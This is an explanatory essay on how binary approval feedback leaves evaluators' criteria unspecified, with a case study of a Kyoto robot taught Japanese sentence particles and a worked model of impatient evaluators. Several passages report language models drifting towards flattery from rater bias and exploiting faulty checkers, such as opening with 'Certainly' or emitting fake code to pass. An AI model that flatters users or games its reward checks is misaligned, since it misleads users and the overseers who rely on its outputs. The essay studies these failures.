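# Human evaluators who are not told what to judge: specification gaps in learning from binary approval feedback

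## What evaluators are asked and what the learner receives

In learning from approval, a person watches what a robot, a software agent or a language model does and signals whether it was good, and the system learns from those signals. The person is the evaluator and the system is the learner. In the simplest version, binary approval feedback, the evaluator either approves or disapproves of the response as a whole. Evaluators usually do this with a button, though *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) also lists speech, gestures and recorded brain signals. The method suits tasks that people find easier to judge than to describe or perform. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) mentions an agent that learned from people's feedback and became better at its task than the people who trained it.

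Makers of language models use a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid raters compare two responses or rate a single one. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward when training the language model.

Suppose someone asks a kitchen speaker how long to boil an egg. The speaker can give the time alone, or give the time and offer to start a timer. It gives the time alone, and the person presses "good". The speaker's software keeps a score for each way of answering and uses those with higher scores more often. The press raises the score of the one just used, and the settings determine how much more likely it becomes. *Stepwise Acquisition of Dialogue Act Through Human-Robot Interaction* (Matsushima, Kanajiri and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that students taught in Kyoto. With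 its settings, when the robot has two untried responses, approving one raises the chance of picking it again from 50 percent to about 65.

The speaker receives only the press, not the reason for it. The person may have liked the answer's brevity or accuracy, or may have been glad that it came immediately. The evaluator's criterion is the aspect, or weighted mix of aspects, on which they base a judgement.

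### Three readings of a button press

The designer has to decide how the learner will use each press. One option is to treat it as a reward, a quantity for the learner to maximise over time. The value of an action is then the press it earns now plus the presses it leads to later, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1: *f*₀ + γ*f*₁ + γ²*f*₂ + … The later terms hardly matter for the kitchen speaker, which answers one question and stops, but they matter a great deal when one action sets up the next. In that case, the learner may find a loop that earns more approval than finishing the job.

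People create positive reward loops without noticing. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 39 people trained virtual dogs to walk along a path into a house while staying out of the garden. Participants responded to individual moves on a scale from a mild shock to treats, which the researchers coded from −1 to +1. The researchers then added up each person's responses along a six-step loop that follows the path and returns to its start through the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, so a dog that maximised reward would walk in circles and never enter the house. Ninety-two percent of participants said a dog would accept two scoldings followed by four praises over nothing, so most did not think dogs were too short-sighted to exploit the loop.

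The more likely explanation is that they meant their praise as information. Ho, Cushman and the same two colleagues later expanded this work into three sets of experiments in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), and concluded that people have a strong bias towards using reward and punishment to signal which actions are correct. On this reading, each press labels an action as right or wrong. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm in *Policy Shaping*, and newer work such as *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still builds on it. The algorithm needs an estimate of the evaluator's consistency, *C*, which is the probability that a given label is correct. If *C* is 0.8, one "right" label makes it 80 percent probable that the action was correct, and two make it 94 percent. This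 calculation assumes, as Griffith and colleagues state, that the evaluator knows the right answer and that wrong labels are random noise.

A press can also reflect how an action compares with what the learner usually does. The relevant quantity is the action's advantage, which is its value minus the average value of the learner's current behaviour in the same situation. As the learner improves, the advantage of a mediocre action falls and eventually turns negative, so an action that deserved praise early in training can deserve blame later. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people behave this way, again with virtual dogs. Participants watched a dog perform badly, passably or well for two runs. In the third run, every dog took the same passable route. On a scale from −50 to 50, the median response to the first step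 of that route was +24 when the dog had been bad before, −23.5 when it had been passable and −18 when it had been good.

A fixed label cannot capture that pattern, so a 2026 review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, favours the comparison reading. But that reading does not fully fit a second experiment in the 2015 study, in which people trained one dog over several simulated days. Their praise for correct steps shrank but stayed positive after the dog was walking the route perfectly, when the advantage of those steps should have been zero.

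The choice matters because, in Zhang and colleagues' tests with simulated feedback, whether these algorithms settled on the intended behaviour depended critically on the feedback matching the type they assumed. The type of feedback may vary with the task and the person, and instructions can change it. But all three readings attach the press to an action, and none identifies which aspect of the response led the evaluator to press. To identify that aspect, the designer depends on what the evaluator has heard beforehand.

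### What evaluators hear before they start

Researchers rarely give evaluators two buttons and no explanation, since participants need some idea of the task. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the closest large example, a dataset of preferences from 3,603 people in five countries. The designers told annotators to rank responses by their own preferences, values and interests, with no external rubric, because they wanted each person's own criterion, whatever it was.

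In most studies whose evaluators are considered uninstructed, however, the evaluators know the goal but are not told which aspects of a response to rate. The students in the Kyoto study knew what the robot should end up able to do, but were not told which factors of its response to evaluate. The dog trainers knew that the dog should reach the house by the path. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful and honest of two responses and mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". An uninstructed evaluator is therefore someone who has not been told which aspects of a response to rate, even if they know what the learner is for.

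Other projects tell evaluators which aspects to judge. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human judgements on language model responses, raters score each response on five described scales and justify the helpfulness score in writing. *PADMÉ* (2026), a paper on testing automated judges of AI agents, has the strictest instructions. Its annotators compare two conversations on a single named criterion and must ignore everything else, so a conversation in which the agent failed its task can still win.

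The boundary between naming a goal and naming an aspect is blurry. HelpSteer3's raters score "helpfulness", among other things, and Anthropic left its crowdworkers to interpret the same word. A rubric that looks like a list of aspects can therefore still leave the evaluator to choose a criterion for one of them. The finished data may then give little indication of which criterion the evaluator chose. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) observe that the reason for a recorded preference is generally unknown, perhaps even to the person who gave it.

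### The specification gap

Each button press involves three sets of aspects: those the designer wants the learner to learn (*D*), those the evaluator can perceive and does judge (*J*), and those the learner can change (*L*). For the kitchen speaker, *D* might contain accuracy and brevity, *J* might contain brevity and speed, and *L* might contain brevity and the offer of a timer. A specification gap is any mismatch among the three sets.

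Feedback works as intended on aspects that lie in all three sets. No press depends on or can alter aspects outside both *J* and *L*, so the training fails to deliver any of these that the designer wanted. The other three combinations all cause trouble.

An aspect can be in *J* but outside *L*, meaning that evaluators judge it but the learner cannot learn it. The standard example is response latency, the time between a person's input and the start of the system's response. The Kyoto robot did not learn when to respond, but Matsushima and colleagues point out that participants may still have rated its timing. A "bad" meant for a slow response is applied to whatever the robot had just done. If all actions are equally slow, this adds noise and slows learning. If one action always takes longer, perhaps because it involves looking something up, impatient evaluators will gradually train the learner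 not to choose it.

An aspect can be learnable but invisible to the evaluator, which places it in *L* but outside *J*. The Kyoto robot learned which internal operation to run, memorising a word or checking it against memory, but the students saw only a nod or a shake of the head. A nod from the wrong operation looks the same as a nod from the right one and earns the same approval. The robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained had a milder version of this problem, because it chose a movement every 33 milliseconds based on image features that its trainer could not see.

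An aspect can also be judged and learnable but unwanted, which puts it in both *J* and *L* but outside *D*. The best-known case in language models is agreement with the user. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, summarise evidence that raters tend to prefer responses that match a user's stated views, and models trained on such preferences drift towards flattery. The learning process works correctly here, but it picks up an unintended aspect, a feature that affects approval but that the designer never meant the learner to acquire.

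The same aspect can belong to different categories in different systems. The Kyoto robot had no control over its latency, so an evaluator's preference for speed was at best harmless noise. A language model that can vary how long it reasons before answering has some control over its latency, so the same preference can train it to reason less. Instructions can only alter *J*. They can stop an evaluator from rating speed, but they cannot make an internal operation visible or give a learner control over something its designers fixed.

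### Reliability and validity

Designers usually judge the quality of their feedback by checking whether evaluators agree. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that this confuses reliability, the extent to which a judgement repeats across evaluators or over time, with validity, the extent to which it measures what the designer wanted measured. Agreement is evidence only of reliability, because annotators may all misread the concept in the same way.

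Evaluators' judgments can be inconsistent even when they know the goal. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) explained the goal to 45 people, then showed them 200 short clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. The second 100 clips repeated the first 100, but participants were not told this. On average, they gave the same verdict, "good" or "bad", on 76.3 percent of the repeated clips, compared with about 50 percent expected from random answers. Each person's pattern of approval also differed significantly from that of 58 percent of the others, even though the task was very simple for a robot task.

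Inconsistency of this kind does not always cancel out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) analysed data on how harmful people find various prompts, and found that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts. A designer can detect inconsistency by repeating items, but repetition will not reveal judgements that are consistent but invalid. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. An annotator who always reads it as "informative" will pass every consistency check, even if the designer meant something else. Other methods, such as asking annotators how they understood the word, are needed to detect the mismatch.

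If ten evaluators all approve the kitchen speaker's quick answers and disapprove its slow ones, and quick and slow answers are equally likely to be correct, the evaluators agree 100 percent of the time but their presses contain no information about correctness. Hiring more evaluators like them does not help, because averaging reduces errors that are independent and centred on the right answer, but not a bias that evaluators share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this point about stress among paid raters. Their claim that stress shifts preferences is an untested hypothesis, but the point about averaging holds for any shared bias, including a preference for speed.

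Agreement among evaluators can make matters worse. Suppose the ten evaluators each press "right" after a quick but wrong answer, and the learner treats the presses as labels with *C* set at 0.8. Griffith and colleagues' formula then gives odds of about a million to one that the answer is correct.

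## A robot taught by students who were not told what to judge

People who teach a beginner often accept a rough attempt at first and ask for more later, a kind of support that psychologists call scaffolding. In a study presented at a neural networks conference in 2019, Matsushima and colleagues at the Kyoto Institute of Technology wanted to know whether people do the same for a robot and whether a robot could use it to learn in steps. They ran two experiments, with 14 students in the first and 12 in the second, and did not tell the students what to judge.

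### Two fruits and three particles

In Experiment 1, a student showed the robot an apple or a banana and spoke one of nine short Japanese sentences. The robot nodded or shook its head, and sometimes also said "nee". The student then pressed + or −.

What the robot should do depends largely on the last syllable of the sentence. Japanese speakers end many sentences with a particle that shows their attitude to what they are saying. "Ringo da yo" ("this is an apple") tells the listener something they presumably did not know. "Ringo da ne" ("this is an apple, isn't it?") asks the listener to agree with something both people already know. "Ringo desu ka" ("is this an apple?") is a question. A good listener stores the new word after *yo* and consults memory after *ka*. After *ne* the listener also consults memory, but may need to show empathy as well. *心的態度を表す機能語の段階的な獲得の計算モデル* (Kanajiri, Oka and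 colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the stepwise model, gives the example "oishisō da ne" ("it looks delicious") and lists expressing empathy among the things the robot learns. A drawn-out *ne*, "nee", expresses this empathy and means roughly "it does, doesn't it?"

A student could therefore see or hear at least two things to judge, the head movement and the speech, and had one button press to judge them with. The robot also had to learn something no student could observe, namely what to do with the word it had just heard.

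### From the sentence to the nod

The robot first chooses between two hidden operations, memorising and recalling. *The Effect of Speech Function on Meaning Acquisition of Sentence-Final Particles* (Teraoka, Hattori and colleagues, 2017) describes how these work in an earlier version of the robot. If it memorises, it pairs the spoken word with the fruit in front of it and always nods. If it recalls, it retrieves a name for the fruit, then nods if the name matches the spoken word and shakes its head if it doesn't. The robot in Matsushima's study also chooses whether to speak and what to say.

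Each option has a score, *Q*, which starts at zero. A + press counts as a reward *r* of 1 and a − press as −1, and each press moves the score a tenth of the way towards the reward:

*Q* ← *Q* + 0.1(*r* − *Q*)

One approval raises an option's score, *Q*, from 0 to 0.1, and a second raises it to 0.19. The robot picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*/0.16), so it picks higher-scoring options more often but still tries the others occasionally. Teraoka and colleagues report these settings, which produce the rise from 50 to about 65 percent after a single approval.

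The same press also changes the robot's vocabulary, which consists of scores for links between fruits and words. If the robot nods at "ringo da ne" and earns a +, the link between the apple and "ringo" should grow stronger. After a head shake, the system reverses the sign of the reward before it updates the link. Suppose the student shows an apple and asks "banana desu ka" ("is it a banana?"), the robot shakes its head, and the student approves. This means that "banana" is the wrong word for the fruit, so the link between the apple and "banana" should weaken. If the student had punished the head shake, the link would have grown stronger, because punishing a "no" implies that the answer was "yes".

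This rule makes sense as long as the student is judging whether the head movement was true. A press doesn't show which criterion the student used, so the designers had to assume one, and they built this one into the sign reversal.

### Four reasons for one minus

Suppose the robot nods in silence and the student presses −. The student may have had any of the four reasons in the table, but the system receives the same −1 in each case and lowers the scores behind the whole response.

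| Why the student pressed − | What would need to change | What the system changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact: the robot agreed to a false sentence | The link between fruit and word | That link, but also the hidden operation and the choice to stay silent, which may both have been right |
| Wrong hidden operation: the robot seems not to have stored the word | The score for that operation after that particle | That score, but also the link to a word that may be correct |
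| Wrong speech: a "nee" was missing | The choice of speech | That choice, but also a correct link and a correct operation |
| Too slow | Nothing the robot can learn | All of them |

A student can notice a false answer, a missing "nee" or a delay immediately, but usually discovers a wrong hidden operation later, if at all. *Concurrent Acquisition of the Meaning of Sentence-Final Particles and Nouns* (Oka, Wu and colleagues, 2013), from the same laboratory, describes the typical case, in which a person rewards a nod and later finds that the robot does not remember the name. By then the reward has already strengthened whatever the robot did.

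A complaint about speed does more damage after a head shake. For example, a student holds up an apple and asks whether it is a banana. The robot recalls "ringo", notices the mismatch and correctly shakes its head, but it takes so long that the impatient student presses −. The system lowers the score for recalling after *ka*, although recalling was right. It then reverses the sign and strengthens the link between the apple and "banana", which makes the robot more likely to call an apple a banana.

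Repetition does not solve the problem if the student applies an unexpected criterion every time. Oka and colleagues tested a simpler robot with five people, one of whom punished every nod that followed *yo*. The paper gives no reason, but perhaps the person took a nod as a claim to have known the name already. This robot always nodded when it memorised a word, so each punishment also counted against memorising, and the robot never learned *yo*. The researchers called these rewards "unusual but consistent" and planned to loosen the fixed link between the hidden operation and the movement, which would have let such a person teach the robot to memorise a word without nodding.

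The laboratory had already seen signs that people judge by their own criteria. In *Meaning acquisition of sentence-final particles yo and ne through human-robot interaction* (Ogami, Wu and colleagues, 2013), eight people rated a robot's sequences of glances and nods. Some sequences were rated the opposite of what the designers expected, and these reversals came mostly from particular participants. Random slips would have been spread more evenly. The researchers concluded that a robot should adapt to each user, which is reasonable for a household robot with one owner but less helpful if a designer wants the robot to learn what the particles mean to Japanese speakers in general.

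### What the 14 students taught

In Experiment 1, seven sessions were short (11 to 55 utterances) and seven were long (100 to 195). Little can be learned about students' criteria from the short sessions, because a student who speaks 11 times and has nine sentences to choose from tries most of them once or not at all, and one or two presses barely change a score. Students who continued for long enough often provided scaffolding, as the researchers had hoped.

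Several robots nevertheless developed habits that nobody had intended. Those taught by three students (P2, P7 and P9 in the paper) stopped saying "nee" even where it fitted. The learning rule may explain this. Suppose "nee" receives three − presses early on, perhaps because the head movement was wrong each time, while silence receives five + presses. The score for "nee" falls to −0.27 and the score for silence rises to 0.41. The robot will then say "nee" in that situation about once in 70 turns. A student who would approve "nee" rarely gets the chance and keeps approving the silent nods, which are also acceptable, so the criterion behind the first few presses in effect determines what the robot learns.

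The presses alone cannot show whether these three students disliked "nee", ignored it or were punishing something else that happened at the same time. A student who found "nee" too familiar for a robot would produce the same result as one who never noticed it.

The robots of P13 and P14 instead nodded at nearly every question, including those that called for a head shake. Here the students' choice of sentences may matter as much as their criterion. Teraoka and colleagues point out that when a sentence is true, both hidden operations, memorising and recalling, lead to a nod. If a student shows an apple and asks "ringo desu ka", the robot therefore earns approval whether it memorises or recalls. After five such approvals for memorising, a robot that has not yet tried recalling will memorise again 93 percent of the time. If the student then asks a false question for the first time and presses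 − when the robot nods, that probability falls only to 84 percent.

Young children do something similar. Okanda (2018), in *Development of preschoolers' abilities to communicate with others using questions*, found that two- and three-year-olds in Japan and Hungary tend to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions, largely regardless of the question. Oka's report on a 2013–2017 grant describes the same bias in an earlier robot from the laboratory. This resemblance does not show that children acquire the bias in the same way. A nod looks right whichever operation produced it, and that is enough to give the robot the bias.

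An evaluator can easily miss this fault, and a researcher's measure can fail to detect it. Teraoka and colleagues scored each robot on whether it chose an acceptable operation for the sentences its own teacher had used, and they counted either operation as correct for a true sentence. One participant stopped after 11 utterances, and his robot scored 100 percent on all three particles. The robot cannot have become 100 percent certain of recalling after so few presses. Its perfect score was possible only because he never spoke a false sentence, so the measure did not test whether it would say "no".

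### Students who became stricter

The 12 students in Experiment 2 showed more clearly that people judge only part of a response. They sometimes judged only the head movement, pressing + for a correct nod and − for a wrong one, regardless of what the robot said.

When a student ignores the robot's speech, a press still changes the speech scores, so the robot receives approval for whatever it happened to say alongside a correct nod. If it was silent the first few times, the score for silence rises, and the robot chooses silence more often and receives more of its later approvals while silent. The robot can therefore develop a firm speech habit even though the student has no opinion about what it says.

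The 2017 robot avoided this confusion because participants rated its movement and its speech with separate presses. But speech seemed to make rating harder in another way. Teraoka and colleagues asked people whether they had rated the robot's actions without hesitation. The average answer was 5.6 among the five people whose robot stayed silent and 3.6 among the 12 whose robot talked, though the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.077). The researchers noted that their instructions had not covered what the robot would say. One participant reported pressing the wrong button at first because he could not make out the robot's "mikan" (mandarin orange).

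Five of the students in Experiment 2 also became stricter and began to punish what they had earlier rewarded. This is a normal part of teaching. A student might accept a silent nod to "oishisō da ne" while the robot is still learning to nod, and later expect a "nee" as well. The virtual-dog trainers in MacGlashan's experiment likewise expected more of the better dogs. In the Kyoto experiment, however, students who became stricter could also start judging a new aspect of the robot's response, such as whether it said "nee".

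Only two of the 12 students taught the robot almost everything, after 94 and 105 utterances.

### How the robot responds to a surprising punishment

Matsushima and colleagues designed the robot to expect tightening. This kind of learner keeps separate scores for each state, which is a set of circumstances it treats as one situation. It learns faster with fewer states, because each press then informs the response to many sentences. Oka and colleagues had given this reason in 2013 for keeping the number of states small, since people will not supply thousands of presses. But the robot cannot respond differently to two sentences in the same state.

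Suppose that one state covers every true sentence ending in *ne*, and that many approvals have given a silent nod a clearly higher score there than any other response. The student now wants a "nee" after "oishisō da ne" and punishes the silent nod. An ordinary learner would lower the nod's score throughout the state. It would become less likely to nod after "ringo da ne", where the student is still content with a silent nod, and more likely again when the student approved the nod there.

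The Kyoto robot instead treats the punishment of a confident action as a sign that the state has been covering two situations. It splits the state so that each part can have its own scores, then continues learning. In the example, remarks about taste would separate from remarks about names, and the robot could learn to say "nee" after one and stay silent after the other. Splitting can also end the habit of nodding at everything. A later model combines this kind of learning with explicit guesses about the speaker's intention. The grant report on that model, *発話意図を表す機能語の獲得と進化の構成的理解* (Oka, 2019), describes a yes-bias early in learning that disappeared once the state space had divided.

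The method relies on unexpected feedback being informative. If the student has become stricter about something the robot can perceive and change, splitting the state is the right response. But a student may also press − after a long run of approvals because they are tired of waiting, or by mistake, as the participant with the mandarin orange did. The robot has no score for delay, so it cannot attribute the press to waiting. It can only split the state by features it represents, such as the words of the sentence, and these may have nothing to do with why the student pressed −.

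A false split reduces the data the robot can use to learn each response. If a student spreads 100 utterances evenly over nine sentences, each gets about 11. Once the robot has separated two sentences that belong together, a press on one no longer helps with the other, and it must learn the same response twice, each time from half the evidence. More confident actions also give a stray press more chances to cause a further split. Even a modest rate of unrelated − presses could therefore matter more to this robot than to one that averages them.

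The robot could guard against this by waiting for the punishment to recur before it split anything. A student who now wants "nee" will punish its absence again the next time, whereas a slip will probably not recur. But waiting would slow the robot's response to real tightening, a serious drawback in sessions this short. Waiting would also fail if an unintended criterion coincided with a feature of the sentence. If the robot always took longer over one kind of sentence, an impatient student would punish that kind consistently, and the split would look justified.

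### The missing comparison

The suspicion about timing predates the 2018 study. In *Meaning Acquisition of Sentence-Final Particles yo and ne* (Ogami, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2012), eight engineering students watched a robot perform a sequence of up to three movements, chosen at random from 84 possible sequences. The movements were looking at the student's face, looking at the fruit the student had named, looking at the other fruit, and nodding. The students pressed "good" or "bad", and the researchers defined the press strictly as a judgement of whether the action suited the utterance.

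In one task, the robot was already looking at the named fruit when the student spoke, so it did not visibly move if the sequence began with "look at the named fruit". The researchers think some students took this for a failure to respond. When the robot then turned to the other fruit, these students may have pressed "bad" because the response was slow as well as wrong. The sequence in which the robot looked at the named fruit once and then at the other fruit twice had the lowest score in the task, −0.875.

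That score is weaker evidence than it looks. In the 2012 study, each score moved halfway towards the reward instead of a tenth of the way, so three "bad" presses and no "good" ones produce exactly −0.875. A single "bad" press gives −0.5, the score of many other sequences near the bottom of the list. Students had therefore pressed "bad" more often for this sequence, but sequences were selected at random, so it may only have come up more often. Looking at the wrong fruit would also have earned a "bad", even without any delay. Slowness is a plausible explanation, and it would mean that defining the press does not guarantee that people keep to the definition, but the data cannot distinguish it from the simpler explanation that the robot looked at the wrong fruit.

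The 2018 study has the same weakness, because Matsushima and colleagues did not measure the effect of timing. They would have needed to record how long each response took and check whether slow responses earned more − presses than fast ones with the same movement and speech. Better still, they could have varied the delay themselves.

The study also had no comparison group of students who knew which factors to rate, so there is no way to tell how much of the robots' strange behaviour came from the missing instructions. A student told to rate the head movement and the speech together might still have asked mostly true questions and produced a robot that always nods. The choice between memorising and recalling would still have been hidden. Instructions might have helped more with "nee", where students could hear the relevant behaviour but some seem to have disregarded it.

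The samples are too small to settle such questions. With two successes among 12 students, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 2 to 48 percent. The best-supported finding is that people with the same goal and the same two buttons rewarded different things, because the researchers could see some rewards follow the head movement and others change direction over time. *Construction and Evaluation of a Self-Attention Model for Semantic Understanding* (2022) describes a later model from the group, but it doesn't answer these questions because the model learns *yo* and *ne* in simulation by predicting missing words, without human button presses.

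## What a learner can recover from one approve-or-disapprove signal

The Kyoto data cannot show how often the students judged the robot's timing, but a simple model is enough to calculate how much such judgments would matter. The model has a learner with two actions, one correct and one wrong, and an evaluator who sometimes judges how quickly the learner responded instead of which action it chose.

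### An impatient evaluator and two actions

The learner follows the rule that Matsushima and colleagues gave their robot. After each press, it updates the score *Q* of the action it has just taken:

*Q* ← *Q* + α(*r* − *Q*)

As before, the reward *r* is +1 or −1, the learning rate α is 0.1, and the learner uses softmax choice, picking each action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/τ). The temperature τ is 0.16. A lower temperature would make the learner pick the higher-scoring action more often.

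On each press, the evaluator judges timing with probability λ and content with probability 1 − λ. When judging content, the evaluator always approves the correct action and never the wrong one. When judging timing, the evaluator approves the correct action with probability *t*_C and the wrong one with probability *t*_W. Overall, the evaluator therefore approves the correct action with probability (1 − λ) + λ*t*_C and the wrong one with probability λ*t*_W.

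A score stops drifting once it equals the average reward for its action. If the evaluator approves an action with probability *p*, that average is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. Subtracting the wrong action's average from the correct action's gives the gap in expected reward:

*D* = 2[(1 − λ) + λ(*t*_C − *t*_W)]

With two actions, softmax choice depends only on this gap, and the chance of choosing correctly is

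*P*(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−*D*/τ))

The values of λ and the timing rates below are invented.

| λ | *t*_C | *t*_W | Approval of correct action | Approval of wrong action | *D* | *P*(correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 1 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 60% | 45% | 0.3 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 52% | 54% | −0.04 | 0.44 |

In the first case, the learner is almost always right even though half the presses don't depend on content. Both actions pass on timing equally often, so timing halves the gap between them from 2 to 1 but favours neither. The result would be the same for any other timing pass rate, as long as both actions shared it.

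The second evaluator judges timing just as often, but the correct action is usually slow, perhaps because the learner has to look something up. The learner still prefers the correct action, though it now errs about one time in eight. If λ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the learner prefers the wrong action. With these timing rates, the preference reverses at λ = 1/(1 + *t*_W − *t*_C), or about 0.59. Even in the worst case, where the wrong action always passes on timing and the correct one never does, λ has to exceed 0.5 for the learner to prefer the wrong action. This limit assumes that the evaluator judges content perfectly whenever they judge it.

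These figures use expected values, but the real scores keep fluctuating because α stays constant and the last 22 presses always carry about 90 percent of the weight in a score. If approvals and disapprovals are equally common, each score has a standard deviation of about 0.23 around its average. In the second case, the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.32, which is larger than the average gap, so the wrong action will sometimes lead for a while. Over a very long session these swings nearly cancel, and the share of correct choices is 0.86 instead of 0.87.

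### Why more data cures noise but not bias

A learner could average out the fluctuations by weighting all presses equally. The uncertainty in the gap then shrinks with the square root of the number of presses. In the first case, the gap reaches twice its standard error, a common threshold for trusting a difference, after about six presses per action. In the second case, this takes about 87 presses per action, more than most of the Kyoto students could have given even if the robot had only two actions to learn.

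In the third case, the learner becomes confident only after about 5,000 presses per action, but it concludes that the wrong action is better, and more data increases its confidence in that mistake.

The same division between noise and bias appears in a much larger kind of system. Engineers train language models on mathematics and programming with automatic checkers that pass or fail each answer, and a pass or a fail enters the calculation just as a press does. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this training when the checker makes mistakes. They found that the outcome depends on the sign of a single number:

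*J* = *P*(approve | good) − *P*(approve | bad)

Bad answers die out if *J* is positive and take over if it is negative. While *J* stays positive, errors only slow the learning.

In the two-action example, *J* is half of *D*, so it equals 0.15 in the second case and −0.02 in the third. Under the equations of Rad and colleagues, however, the learner would end up always right in the second case and always wrong in the third, rather than stopping at 87 or 44 percent. The Kyoto rule ties each score to an approval rate, which limits how far apart two scores can get. The language-model method keeps pushing in the same direction as long as any gap remains, so a small bias does more damage under that method. Even in the second case, a learner that starts out giving good and bad answers equally often improves only about 15 percent as fast as it would with an error-free checker.

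The result concerns single pass-or-fail signals and assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is good or bad. Rad and colleagues confirmed the switch at *J* = 0 by training a small model to write Python with artificial errors in its rewards. However, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, notes that besides slowing learning, random errors lower the final result when training has a fixed budget and a penalty for moving far from the original model.

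*J* can also be positive on average but negative on some questions. Suppose an evaluator has λ = 0.6, and four in five questions are easy, with right and wrong answers taking equally long. *J* is 0.4 on those questions and −0.02 on the remaining fifth, where the right answer is slow. The average is about 0.32, yet training favours the wrong answer on the slow questions. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found a similar pattern with naturally occurring errors in programming tests. Wrongly rewarded programs did not become more common overall, as the theory predicts when *J* is positive, but nearly half of the reward given in error went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on predictable tasks.

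### A learner that controls its own delay

So far the timing rates have been fixed, as they were for the Kyoto robot. A learner that can vary its delay can answer faster for an impatient evaluator, but this helps only if it can still answer correctly. A quick, correct answer meets both criteria, so they no longer conflict.

Often, though, accuracy takes time. Suppose a quick answer always passes on timing and a slow one never does, and write *a*_Q and *a*_S for the chances that the quick and slow answers are right. The evaluator approves the quick answer with probability λ + (1 − λ)*a*_Q and the slow one with probability (1 − λ)*a*_S. Slowness pays only if

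*a*_S − *a*_Q > λ/(1 − λ)

If an evaluator judges timing on one press in five (λ = 0.2), a slow answer must therefore be more than 25 percentage points more accurate than a quick one to earn more approval. If extra time raises accuracy from 70 to 90 percent, the quick answer still wins, with 76 percent approval against 72. At λ = 0.5, no gain in accuracy is large enough. With fixed delays, the learner's preference reversed only when the evaluator judged timing most of the time. Here, judging timing on one press in five is enough to make the learner give up 20 points of accuracy.

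Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied errors that a learner can trigger or avoid in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately introduced errors into the checker. When the checker flipped verdicts at random, training took longer but accuracy reached a similar level. When it accepted every answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to begin with that word, and their accuracy levelled off below its usual level. When the accepted word was "python", the models produced something that looked like code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

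The word "certainly" can precede correct working, but "python" replaced the working. A learner could get faster by trimming pleasantries, which would leave the working intact as "certainly" does, or by skipping the calculation, as happened with "python".

Mistaken rejections did less harm than mistaken approvals. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models switched format and then learned normally. An impatient evaluator makes both kinds of mistake, accepting quick wrong answers and rejecting slow correct ones. The learner can then get correct answers approved only if it finds a quick way to produce them.

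Egashira and colleagues also found that a checker's initial error rate poorly predicted the outcome. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but produced worse results. Longer training did not reliably help. Using a perfect checker on one step in ten mostly eliminated the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required one on every second step. The researchers planted the checkers' errors in arithmetic tasks, so the percentages are weak evidence about human evaluators, but the mechanism requires only a single binary reward and a feature that the learner controls.

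### Criteria that leave the same presses

A designer cannot tell from the record of presses alone whether an evaluator has a timing bias. In the second case of the worked example, the evaluator approves the correct action 60 percent of the time and the wrong one 45 percent. An evaluator who judges timing half the time, with approval rates of 0.2 for the correct action and 0.9 for the wrong one, would produce these figures, but so would one who judges timing 85 percent of the time, with a rate of about 0.53 for both actions. The record supplies two numbers and the criterion has three unknowns (λ, *t*_C and *t*_W), so infinitely many criteria fit, however many presses the designer collects.

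If the designer made both actions equally fast, the first evaluator's approval gap would grow from 15 percentage points to 50, while the second evaluator's would stay at 15. To tell the two evaluators apart, the designer has to vary the delay separately from the content or gather other evidence.

Even a numerical score can hide how responses differ. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, note that a critic could give 0.8 both to a redundant but correct response and to a compact one full of typos. A binary verdict leaves out more. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, treats each verdict as a hidden score that the judge compares with a cutoff, so any change in the score that does not cross the cutoff does not change the verdict. Adding a middle grade exposes some of these changes. But if a response's style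 makes it look better on every criterion, in proportion to how strongly each criterion reflects general quality, no number of grades can separate this effect from real improvement. This limit applies to verdicts on single responses, however the hidden scores are distributed. The experiments used an AI judge and constructed examples, and a search for a naturally occurring style effect that exactly matched this pattern found none.

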